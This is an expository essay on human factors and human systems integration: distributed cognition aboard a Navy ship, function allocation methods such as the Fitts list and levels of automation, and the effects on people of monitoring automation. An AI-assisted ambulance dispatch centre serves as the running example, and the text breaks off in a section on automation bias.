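# Human factors and human systems integration: dividing cognitive work among people, AI, organisations and their surroundings

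## What human factors and human systems integration are, and where cognitive work takes place

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the science and profession of fitting work systems to people. Its practitioners study how people interact with the other parts of a system, such as tools, colleagues, rules and rooms, and apply what they learn to design. The International Ergonomics Association, which treats the two names as interchangeable, defines the field as having two aims, to "optimize human well-being and overall system performance". *What is Ergonomics?* dates this definition to 2000, and HFES, the American professional society, has adopted it. Because both aims count, a warehouse that raises its output by setting a pace that injures its staff has failed at ergonomics.

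According to *Socioergonomics* (Boy, 2021), physiologists dominated the field after the Second World War, psychologists dominated it from the early 1980s, when personal computers spread, and sociologists and anthropologists are now joining them. The psychologists brought a greater interest in cognitive work, which means noticing, interpreting, remembering, planning, deciding and checking, whoever or whatever does it.

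An ambulance dispatch centre has a lot of cognitive work to divide. Call-takers question callers and type what they hear. Dispatchers judge which emergency is worst, choose a vehicle and send it, while a supervisor watches how many ambulances remain free across the region. Suppose the centre adds an AI system that ranks the emergencies, assigns vehicles and plans their routes. Someone then has to decide what the dispatchers will still do, and what they must see and know to do it.

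### Human systems integration and its domains

Engineers used to consider such questions late. *Human Systems Integration*, by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, describes how most projects centred on the technology and left human considerations to training. The equipment was hard to use and maintain, staffing and training were expensive, and the risk of catastrophic loss rose. The US Army was among the first to change this. In 1986 it started the Manpower and Personnel Integration programme (MANPRINT), which made human considerations a standard part of systems engineering throughout a system's acquisition. The rest of the US Department of Defense adopted the approach, as did other armed forces and civilian agencies. The British Ministry of Defence calls it human factors integration.

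Human systems integration (HSI) is thus the engineering and management practice of handling all human-related matters together across a system's whole life, from the first requirements to disposal. The American department, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), still works with seven domains, as DoW's *Human Systems Integration* sets out. In outline they are:

- Manpower: how many people, in what mix of jobs, it takes to operate, maintain and support the system.
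- Personnel: the aptitudes, knowledge and experience those people need.
- Training: how they gain their skills and keep them, singly and as teams.
- Human factors engineering: the fit of interfaces, tasks and working areas to people's bodies, senses and thinking.
- Safety and occupational health: design features that lower the risk of accident, injury and illness.
- Force protection and survivability: the protection of people against attack and other hostile conditions.
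- Habitability: living and working conditions, such as light, air, noise and food, that sustain health and morale.

Human factors engineering is a single domain of HSI, and Schwartz and colleagues describe it as mainly the design of interfaces between people and machines. The science of human factors is much broader and also contributes to several of the other domains.

The domains are handled together because saving in one often means spending more in another. If the dispatch centre uses its new AI to run a night shift with three dispatchers instead of five, it saves on manpower. But those three must still be able to run the region by hand when the AI fails, which requires more experienced people, more practice and probably a different screen. If a separate office handles each domain, the project team may discover this only after the posts have been cut. DoW credits HSI with better use of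 manpower, lower training costs and less maintenance time, but gives no figures.

The list of domains is not settled either. Schwartz and colleagues note that organisations tend to fit the domains to their existing departments. The British defence standard includes a domain for social and organisational matters, while the American list of seven has no separate domain for them. This matters somewhat for the dispatch centre, because a rule about who may overrule the AI does not clearly belong under any of the American domains.

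### Distributed cognition aboard a Navy ship

Anyone who wants to divide cognitive work needs some idea of where it happens. According to the view called distributed cognition, it is spread over people, tools and surroundings, not confined to single minds. Edwin Hutchins began by studying individuals. In the summer of 1984, as a civilian scientist in a US Navy laboratory, he set out to learn how they think in their natural working surroundings. Hutchins (1995) writes in *Cognition in the Wild* that he realised how social the thinking was only after his first period at sea. He then took the whole navigation team as his unit of study and described it as a computing system with people among its parts.

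For most of a voyage, one person navigates alone. When a ship enters or leaves port, however, the calculations may exceed what any individual can manage, and a team takes over, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. On the *Palau*, Hutchins's pseudonym for one ship, the team had up to ten members. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* lists the four connected places where they worked: the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting position on each side of the ship.

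Their basic task was the fix, which meant determining the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of separately signed reviews of Hutchins's book, describes the steps. On a signal over the intercom, two observers, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks that the team had chosen beforehand. Each observer used an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale from the gyrocompass, to read a landmark's bearing, or direction. He reported the number over the intercom to a recorder, who wrote it in the log and repeated it aloud. The plotter then used a hoey, a tool like a protractor, to draw the bearings as lines on the chart. The lines formed a small triangle, and the ship lay inside it. Meanwhile, another sailor measured the depth of the water. The navigator and his assistant supervised the work, interpreted the results and gave orders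 to the helmsman.

No one person ever knew everything that was going on. A bearing started as a direction in the world, then became digits on a scale, speech, writing in a log, and finally a line on a chart. Hutchins understands computation this way, as the passage of a representation through a series of media, some inside people's heads and some outside. He claims that a group has cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually, and that these properties depend on how the group organises itself. He makes no special claim about what goes on within the individual.

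Error correction is one such property. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships during real operations, and recorded three of them. Team members made surprisingly many errors, but the team caught and corrected virtually all of them before they could affect its final output. Geometry helped, because two lines are enough to fix a position and the third serves as a check. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows and the plotter can see it. The sailors' career path also helped, though nobody seems to have planned this. Sailors start by taking bearings and move up to processing them, so whoever receives a faulty number has once done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Team members also overheard one another, and some ships appointed an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watched how the others did the calculations.

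The same arrangement let some errors through. A bearing observer could do his job by treating the bearing as three digits rather than a direction, so he often missed implausible readings that he could have recognised. Seifert and Hutchins add that under a heavy workload, hurried people may make more errors and have less attention left for noticing other people's.

These observations of crews at work explain well how an error came to light, but they cannot show how much each safeguard contributed, because nobody removed one to test its effect. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) accept more generally that field observation sometimes leaves the conclusions open, and they propose experiments modelled on the natural work to narrow them down.

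Hollan and colleagues also argue more generally that an analyst should include in a cognitive system all the elements that work together on a function, wherever they are, and should allow that events outside the skull can be part of the cognitive process. Cognitive work may then be spread among the members of a group, between people and material things, or over time. The chart on the *Palau* is an example of work spread over time, because surveyors did much of the navigator's work years before he came aboard.

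The same problem can be solved with different divisions of labour. Hutchins compares navigation on the *Palau* with traditional Micronesian navigation, whose practitioners meet the same basic constraints without a chart. They sight islands near their route against the motion of the sun and stars, and imagine an island where none is in view. Spreading the work further does not always improve it. When Hutchins simulated groups of connectionist networks (simple artificial neural networks) that exchanged information, more communication did not always lead to better results.

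These observations are compatible with the view that only the sailors think and that the charts and sights merely help them. Philosophers of mind have reason to care whether that view is right, but a designer does not need to settle it. Either way, replacing the paper chart with a screen may change which errors the plotter can see.

### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came to a related idea from engineering. In their 1983 paper *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, they argued that analysts should treat operator and machine together as one cognitive system, which uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. Such a unit is called a joint cognitive system, and analysts judge it by how well it stays in control, which means keeping the process on course and recovering from disturbances.

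*Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) also uses control to draw the boundary. Anything that matters to the unit's performance belongs inside if the unit can control it, and otherwise belongs to the environment. By this rule, the dispatch centre's joint system includes the ambulances but not the road traffic. The AI is harder to place. It belongs inside if dispatchers can correct its assignments, but looks more like part of the environment if they can neither correct it nor switch it off.

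Hollnagel distinguishes four modes of control, and staff at the dispatch centre could go through all of them in one bad night. In the strategic mode, the supervisor thinks hours ahead and moves ambulances towards districts that will need them. In the tactical mode, dispatchers follow known procedures. When calls pile up, they may slip into the opportunistic mode and respond to whatever is most conspicuous. In the scrambled mode, they choose their next action almost at random.

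The two ideas overlap, and both study people and tools together, but they lead to different investigations. A student of distributed cognition would follow an address from the caller to the ambulance driver's screen, noting each change of form, each place where an error could occur, and each person able to notice it. Hollnagel and Woods would be more interested in a night when calls surge and the radio fails, and in whether the centre as a whole keeps ahead of events. Their approach supplies a standard of performance, which detailed tracing alone does not, but tracing is still needed to find out why a centre falls short of that standard.

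### People, technology, organisation and environment

It is convenient to sort the places where cognitive work can sit under four headings. The entries for the dispatch centre below are illustrations.

| Place | On the ship's bridge | In the dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recognising a landmark; doubting a fix that looks wrong | Hearing that a caller is short of breath; doubting a ranking |
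| Technology | Alidade, gyrocompass, hoey | The AI's rankings, assignments and routes |
| Organisation | Who reports to whom; the three-minute cycle; the career ladder | Who may overrule the AI; how one shift briefs the next |
| Environment | Landmarks on shore; a narrow channel | A room where dispatchers overhear each other; traffic |

Hollan and colleagues regard social organisation as a kind of cognitive architecture because it largely determines how information flows through a group, and the pattern of that flow affects what the group can work out. On the *Palau*, the order of promotion helped to catch errors, just as the third line on the chart did.

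The published model closest to this list is Boy's Technology-Organizations-People model. In this model, a project designs its technology, its organisation and people's activities at the same time and in small steps, whereas an older style of engineering built the machine first and added a user interface afterwards. Boy places all three inside an environment, meaning the field in which the system operates, such as health care, an airspace or a battlefield. He also proposes an organisational readiness scale to accompany the familiar technology readiness scale.

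None of this is an established theory of where cognition takes place. Boy wrote *Socioergonomics* as a position paper, and his chapter *Human Systems Integration and Design* presents another scheme, the AUTOS pyramid, as a deeper framework than his three-part model. The four headings are useful because they bring together research that developed separately on attention and workload, automation, organisations, and tools and surroundings. The headings overlap, since a chart, for example, is both a piece of technology and part of the plotter's surroundings.

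Sorting work under headings can also tempt people to study each heading by itself. Boy warns that engineers often treat the components of a system as though they could be separated like Lego blocks. Surgeons can separate some organs from the body for a while, but not the brain, and he thinks designers similarly need to know which parts of a work system can survive separation. For example, a dispatcher might perform well with the AI in a quiet test room, where she can't overhear the colleagues whose voices normally alert her to a second call about the same crash.

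"Environment" has two meanings that need to be kept apart. It can mean surroundings that carry information, such as landmarks, an open log or a voice on the intercom. Hollan and colleagues use this sense when they describe the environment as a reservoir of resources for reasoning. It can also mean conditions that limit action, such as a narrow channel, a shortage of free ambulances, darkness or heat. Designers can enrich the information, but they must plan around the limits or try to ease them. One feature of a room can both inform and limit. Open talk among dispatchers spreads news that nobody thought to send, but it also makes a faint caller harder to hear. Acoustic panels that reduce the noise may also keep dispatchers from overhearing that news.

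"Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means that the model completes alone about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long, although METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with tools and little direction, could therefore take over whole stretches of noticing, deciding and checking that used to pass from person to person. Since it also fails at about half of the tasks of that length, it is again unclear what people should keep doing.

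## Assigning functions to people or machines: capability lists and levels of automation

Function allocation means deciding whether people, machines or both together perform each function of a system. The dispatch centre will end up with an allocation even if nobody chooses one, because the supplier's engineers will automate what their software can do and leave the rest to the dispatchers. Designers who want to choose the allocation have mostly used lists of what people and machines are each good at, and scales of how much of a task the machine performs.

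### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, studying air traffic control, published a list comparing people with the machines of the day. People were better at noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reprints the list.

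AI has since matched or overtaken people at several of the abilities the list assigned to them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) summarises the evidence on deep learning, in which a machine learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Such systems recognise images about as well as people do on restricted tasks, and they beat people at some games and some kinds of medical diagnosis. They can therefore do much of what the list called "perceiving patterns". They can also do a good part of inductive reasoning, since deep learning draws general patterns from examples, and they easily outperform people at this when there is a great deal of data or very little time. Computers have long stored more than anyone can remember, and language models can now also pick out the stored facts relevant to a question, which the list left to people.

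AI's lead is less secure when conditions change. An AI trained on emergency calls from ten ordinary years may rank calls badly in the first week of an exceptional heatwave, because the new calls don't resemble the old ones. The machine column of the capability list needs revising too. Ordinary software repeats a routine identically every time, but a language model may occasionally invent an address.

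Improvisation and judgement are harder to score. General-purpose models already perform tasks they were not specifically trained for. Even so, nearly all the papers on human oversight that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed reserve decisions for people because, the reviewers say, machines cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise. That reason weakens as models improve. A dispatcher may still have to make the decision because someone must be accountable for it, but comparing abilities cannot settle questions of accountability.

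Critics called the list static and outdated long before deep learning. Yet when Older and colleagues (1997) collected practitioners' opinions, the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique.

### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank took another approach in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. They described ten ways of sharing a decision between a person and a computer, which became known as the levels of automation. For assigning an ambulance, and following the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the scale in 2000, the levels are:

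1. The dispatcher chooses and sends a vehicle without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one vehicle.
5. The computer sends the recommended vehicle if the dispatcher approves.
6. The computer gives the dispatcher a limited time to veto, then sends the vehicle.
7. The computer sends the vehicle and always informs the dispatcher afterwards.
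8. The computer sends the vehicle and informs the dispatcher only if she asks.
9. The computer sends the vehicle and informs the dispatcher only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer chooses and sends the vehicle, and the dispatcher has no part in it.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the dispatcher doesn't respond. If the dispatcher is busy with a caller, the system sends no ambulance at level 5 but does send one at level 6. Dickerson and colleagues call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

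A single level of automation for a whole function hides which parts are automated, because a machine may gather all the facts and decide nothing, or decide using facts that a person has typed in. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a function into four stages, each of which can have a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. They favoured high automation in the early stages and thought that people should keep authority over decisions, so their scheme retains much of the Fitts list.

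### Assigning a vehicle by each method

Suppose two designers at the dispatch centre work separately on the function "assign a vehicle". One uses the 1951 list to compare the abilities of people and machines, and the other sets a level of automation for each stage. They might produce the following results.

| Stage | With the Fitts list | With stages and levels |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring: where each ambulance is and whether it is free | Machine, because it can follow many vehicles at once | Automatic, with dispatchers able to correct an entry |
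| Analysing: how soon each could arrive | Machine, because this is calculation | Automatic, with doubtful estimates marked |
| Choosing: which one to send | Dispatcher, because someone must judge which patient can wait | Level 5 for life-threatening calls, level 6 for the others |
| Acting: sending the order to the crew | Machine, because this is routine | Automatic once the choice stands |

The two designers disagree about who should choose the vehicle. The designer with the list gives the whole choice to the dispatcher, which leaves no place for the AI's recommendation. If he updated the list to note that the AI compares forty vehicles faster than anyone can, he might give the whole choice to the AI instead. The designer with the levels can share the choice between the dispatcher and the AI, and can treat a cardiac arrest differently from a sprained ankle.

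But she cannot derive those settings from the scale. Whether level 6 is acceptable for a sprained ankle depends on how often the AI is wrong, how bad the consequences are and how busy the dispatchers will be. To judge that, she needs the kind of comparison her colleague was making, but his list would have to describe this AI and these dispatchers rather than machines and people in general.

### Leftovers, substitution and the single operator

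Both tools have drawn heavy criticism. One complaint is that people get whatever functions are left over. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) describes a common strategy in which engineers automate as many functions as the technology permits and assume that a person will do the rest. The person is often left to monitor the automation, which people do badly, and to take over in unusual conditions, when they most need support. Fitts had advised that machines should monitor people instead. The leftover tasks may also not form a coherent job. A dispatcher might have to correct misspelt addresses, approve transfers between hospitals and handle every call that the AI rejects, and none of these tasks would teach her what she needs for the others.

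Dekker and Woods raised a deeper objection in 2002. They argued that machines do not simply substitute for people, because moving a function from a person to a machine changes the remaining functions and creates new ones. Feigh and Pritchett give an example from flying, in which the automatic throttle controls an aircraft's speed and the pilot controls its pitch. Although the two functions are assigned separately, they are physically coupled, so each change of speed alters the pitch and the pilot has to compensate. Moving a function can also take away knowledge that a person gained by performing it. A dispatcher who assigns vehicles herself knows where they are as a by-product of the work. Once an AI assigns them, she has to make a separate effort to find out, so she saves less work than the task originally took.

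The scale also describes only one person using one machine for one task. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that real operations rarely look like this. At the dispatch centre, the AI may send an ambulance for one dispatcher when a neighbouring dispatcher was keeping it for his own district. Level 5 correctly describes the first dispatcher's approval but leaves out the second dispatcher.

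The same paper questions the assumptions behind the levels. Levels 2 to 6 assume that a person can judge the machine's suggestions, yet Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. Levels 7 to 10 assume that the machine can work without that judgement, which is unwise if it sometimes fails or makes things up. Some arrangements also fit no level. In a study of military transport scheduling by Roth and colleagues (2018), changing circumstances usually made the machine's options obsolete. When planners could adjust the assumptions behind the options and add their own, they considered more possibilities than they might have found alone.

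Defenders of the older tools can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Even *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* accepts that designers must still consider the strengths and limits of people and machines. An allocation that gives someone a function they cannot perform will fail, however well the parties collaborate. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports a defence of the levels by automation researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley. They argue that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that a system can change level during operation, and that designers have to make these choices anyway. They also say the levels let researchers determine how automation affects workload, performance and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next).

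The evidence for this last claim comes from experiments that systematically varied the level of automation while people and automation performed simulated tasks together. Automation helped people most when it gathered and integrated information. People were least aware of the situation, and least able to recover from the automation's errors, when it carried out an entire function. This is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Intermediate levels preserved more awareness than full automation did, though generally not enough to overcome the problem. Kaber and Endsley also found in 2004 that the level mainly affected awareness, while workload depended more on how much of the time the automation was in control.

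Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, point to a frustrating discrepancy between what such models predict and what observers see in real life. They welcome his suggestion that the models should also include teamwork and trust. The experiments support a modest use of the levels. The dispatch centre can use them to predict that a design at level 7 will probably leave its dispatchers less aware than one at level 5, but not to predict how six dispatchers, a supervisor and an AI will perform together on a Saturday night.

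### A procedure for allocating functions

A project team can combine the published advice into five steps. The resulting allocation has to meet Feigh and Pritchett's standard. Each party must be capable of each function it receives, and of all its functions together under realistic conditions. The coordination must be manageable, and the allocation must suit the way the work unfolds over time. Finally, the team must choose the allocation deliberately, which means before anyone builds the interfaces. If the team finds a bad allocation later, a redesign may cost so much that managers resort to extra procedures and training instead.

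The team starts by listing the functions without saying who performs them. It breaks "assign a vehicle" into knowing where each ambulance is, estimating arrival times, judging who can wait, choosing a vehicle, sending the order, checking that the crew has received it, and keeping enough ambulances free for the next call. Feigh and Pritchett call such functions taskwork and distinguish them from teamwork, the coordination needed once several parties share the tasks. For example, explaining to the AI why a crew is unavailable is teamwork that nobody had to do before there was an AI. Since every allocation creates its own teamwork, the team must extend the list for each alternative it drafts.

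Next it sets the criteria, preferably before anyone favours a particular design. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Functional allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, report that most methods compare capabilities first and then consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety. They also discuss charts that plot how well a person would perform a function against how well a machine would. If neither would perform it acceptably, the designers need to redesign the function before assigning it. Joe and colleagues add that the comparison almost always concerns individuals, though teams do much of the work.

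Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd (2013) want a wider group to set the criteria. They regard allocation as a decision about the whole work system, so they think the people who commission, sponsor, build and use the system should all take part. They want allocation to have its own explicit, early stage, with evidence for each choice and the options expressed as risks. At the dispatch centre, the finance director would then have to say how much delay to a cardiac patient he would accept in return for a smaller night shift, whereas he might never have to if the software team decided alone.

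Then come the alternatives, of which there should be several. Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) make exploring different distributions of work one of four activities in their approach. The others are analysing what the work demands, examining how people and machines depend on one another in routine and unexpected conditions, and weighing the alternatives against each other. The dispatch centre might draft three:

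- Shortlist: the AI offers three vehicles and the dispatcher chooses one (level 3).
- Consent: the AI proposes one vehicle and sends it when the dispatcher approves (level 5).
- Veto: the AI sends its choice after fifteen seconds unless the dispatcher stops it (level 6).

Before comparing them, the team checks that whoever is responsible for a function also has authority over it. Feigh and Pritchett define authority as belonging to whoever carries out the function, and responsibility as belonging to whoever is accountable for the outcome, within the organisation and in law. A machine can have authority, but it can't be held accountable, so responsibility stays with a person. Under the veto design, the dispatcher is responsible for every assignment, but her authority is only nominal if she is on the telephone for the whole fifteen seconds. The centre can lengthen the interval or let her pause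 the AI with one key. It can also make whoever approved the fifteen-second rule responsible for assignments that nobody had time to examine. If none of these changes is acceptable, the team should drop the design.

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a companion to Feigh and Pritchett's paper, proposes measures for comparing allocations on eight issues and demonstrates them in a computer simulation of an airliner's flight deck during descent. The examples on the right adapt these measures to the dispatch centre.

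| Issue | What the dispatch centre could examine |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many decisions fall due at once in a surge |
| Stability of the work environment | Whether dispatchers can foresee their next tasks |
| Mismatch of responsibility and authority | How many assignments a dispatcher answers for but could not have stopped |
| Incoherence | Whether each person's functions make up a sensible job |
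| Interruption | How often alerts cut into an emergency call |
| Boundary conditions | How often calls fall outside what the AI can handle |
| Limits on adaptation | Whether dispatchers can change their way of working under pressure |
| Mission performance | How soon a suitable ambulance reaches the patient |

Some of these can be measured by simple counting. The team can measure coherence as the percentage of functions that belong entirely to one party, and workload by adding up the tasks due at each moment and looking at the peaks. Suppose a dispatcher needs 30 seconds to check a proposed vehicle. At 30 proposals an hour, the consent design takes 15 minutes of her hour, which seems comfortable. In a surge of 120 an hour, it takes the full hour and leaves no time to answer radio messages. A weekly average would not show this, which is one reason Feigh and Pritchett insist that many faults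 appear only in simulation or real operation.

The measures can conflict. The veto design would do better on workload in that surge but worse on matching responsibility to authority. The 2014 paper therefore advises considering all the measures together, and the team still has to decide which matters more.

The test should also include the dispatchers without the AI and the AI without the dispatchers. In HFES's keynote summary, *Human Factors Considerations for Enhancing Joint Human-AI Performance*, Emilie Roth points out that adding a person can sometimes produce worse results than the machine alone, and that a wrong recommendation can make a person do worse than they would have done unaided. If the consent design does no better than the AI alone, the approval step adds delay and gives false reassurance.

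Large projects have used procedures of this kind. Ernst, Militello and Roth describe a method with six activities. Analysts first represent the future setting, the thinking the work requires and the demands the setting will make. They then refine the resulting design concepts by exploring interdependencies, modelling and simulation, and analysing trade-offs. Ernst and colleagues applied the method to crewing and function allocation for a US Army reconnaissance aircraft on an attack mission. The aircraft did not yet exist, so analysts had to imagine much of the work, as the dispatch centre must before its AI arrives.

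### What the reviews of allocation methods found

Dickerson and colleagues work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews how applicants for reactor licences divide functions between operators and automation. The main technical basis for its guidance on allocation dates from 1983, and they wanted to know whether anything better had appeared since. They searched three databases with 64 keywords and had 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. They cut these to 2,088 by reading titles, to 638 by reading abstracts, and to 164 after a first look at the full texts. The final set had 123 sources, including 44 found through reference lists.

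About 39 per cent of the sources used purely qualitative methods, 24 per cent quantitative ones and 27 per cent a mixture, and the quantitative methods were not significantly newer. Few papers mentioned the Fitts list by name, though Dickerson and colleagues saw its influence throughout. Of the 123 sources, 112 discussed levels of automation to some extent. The literature overwhelmingly favoured levels 5 and 6, usually with the machine perceiving and identifying and a person deciding. The papers that discussed keeping people involved favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it in advance.

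This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. Most of the qualitative frameworks derive from the same two publications on levels and stages, so they are not independent. The reviewers also excluded the results for any keyword that returned more than 1,000, to keep the work manageable, and they name function allocation and levels of automation as examples of such broad topics. They will have recovered some of the lost papers by following up reference lists. They also excluded research on driving, and the review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

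Their most original point concerns functions that neither people nor computers perform. When a tube in a steam generator breaks, the reactor normally shuts down automatically and operators isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, the natural circulation of water can cool the fuel with no person or computer controlling it. Older allocation methods have no suitable category for this. The designer of a dispatch centre can likewise sometimes remove a function instead of assigning it. If ambulances wait near the places where most emergencies happen, choosing among them is often easy.

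In *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, Begum and Aqlan (2025) reviewed research on people and machines that work as teams. They searched one database, Web of Science, for papers from 2000 to 2024 and found 10,058, then narrowed the search to 5,467. They kept 149 for a statistical analysis of authors, keywords and references, and read 17 closely. They sorted the findings into five themes: integration and coordination, trust and cooperation, approaches to allocation, design frameworks, and human safety. They conclude that most research on such teams takes a technical perspective. Several of the 17 papers propose frameworks that their inventors tested in simulation rather than in a working control room.

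Neither review compares projects that followed a formal allocation procedure with projects that did not, so the benefit of the procedure itself remains unproven. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, recall that the engineer Robert Fuld attacked formal function allocation in 1993 as a problematic and frustrating way to pursue practical design. They were more surprised by the lack of response than by the criticism, because major textbooks still recommended the method.

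Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts and his colleagues had already called for research to measure how well people and machines perform the same tasks. In 1985, Price still found that allocation methods depended on human performance data that might not exist. Dickerson and colleagues hope to collect some of this data with simplified control-room simulators, in which large numbers of non-experts can try different allocations cheaply. These simulators mainly test practised skills and rule-following, so they can provide much less information about the judgements that most writers on the subject want to leave to people.

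## What monitoring automation does to people

The allocation literature mostly gives people the job of approving or vetoing what a machine proposes, and of taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers process plants and aircraft, that people can hardly do this job well because automation takes away what they need for it. The argument is still influential, and recent work on AI agents, such as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), starts from it.

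### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts from the strategy that Feigh and Pritchett later criticised, in which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. She focuses on what operators need in order to monitor the system and take over from it. They used to gain most of this by controlling the process by hand.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

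Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which later generations would not have.

An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must make decisions with very little information. Something is also likely to have gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

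People monitoring automation cannot keep watching for events that rarely happen. They also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than they do and considers more factors. Bainbridge adds that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate, the person monitoring it has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

She concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone still controlling the process could do. A dispatcher who has approved the AI's assignments for two years would face such a task on the night the AI loses track of half the vehicles. The dispatcher would have to find forty ambulances, remember how long it takes to cross the city on a Saturday evening, and assign vehicles faster than ever before.

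Bainbridge also allows for exceptions. A process that is simple and cheap to stop can shut down automatically, so nobody has to take over. Operators who handle alarms all day get plenty of practice. The problem is worst when the automation rarely fails, the process cannot stop and a person must act quickly, as in emergency dispatch with a good AI. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

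### Failing vigilance

Bainbridge drew on experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950 for her claim that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A long period without faults makes monitoring worse. Requiring operators to keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

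Her own answer was an automatic alarm with a sound signal, but alarms have since become a problem themselves. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites clinical studies which found that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms are invalid, and reports that nurses in intensive care may face 350 alarms per bed per day. Teams that watch computer networks for attacks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot act on 67 per cent of them, though these figures come from Vectra AI, which sells detection software. People reasonably learn to ignore alarms that are nearly always false, but this slows their response to the real ones.

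AI agents can cause the same overload because many stop to ask for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mackworth's half hour is a historical result about displays on which little happens, so it cannot predict how long a dispatcher who receives a proposal every minute will keep approving them attentively. *Looks Fine to Me* notes that researchers still understand little about how the quality of oversight changes as people keep working with an AI.

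### The out-of-the-loop problem

According to the National Academies, people have difficulty recovering from automation's errors because they monitor it poorly, get poor feedback from it, and are less engaged. Competing tasks add to the difficulty. Organisations often automate work so that people can do something else, and their attention then goes to that other work.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues measured the effect across 18 experiments from the literature. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level, a later stage or both. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a higher score, to −1, when it always goes with a lower one.

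| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation helped while it worked and did harm when people had to take over from it. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Results varied, however, and of the experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no change and two found an improvement. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The method also leaves out the size of each difference, so nobody can use it to estimate how many errors or seconds a more automated design would add.

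Onnasch and colleagues suspect that the greatest harm comes when automation that analyses information begins to choose the action as well. Six experiments compared designs on either side of this step. Crossing it correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a takeover (−0.90). The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a takeover, and members of the same research team ran both. If the result holds, an AI that estimates arrival times will do less harm to the dispatchers' readiness to take over than one that picks the vehicle.

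Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to such evidence is more basic. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so they doubt that anyone can deduce from experimental data how people will perform in complex ones.

All 18 experiments predate today's language models. The takeover results also come from complete breakdowns, after which participants had to do the task by hand. A language model may instead keep producing plausible but wrong answers, so a dispatcher may have to discover the failure before taking over. Bainbridge had already advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can contain it.

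### Automation bias

People can also fail to correct a machine's mistake while looking straight at it. In Volvo's test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers across three experiments supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The published crash rate covers 76 of the drivers, of whom 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) also reports that 21 drivers crashed and 55 did not.

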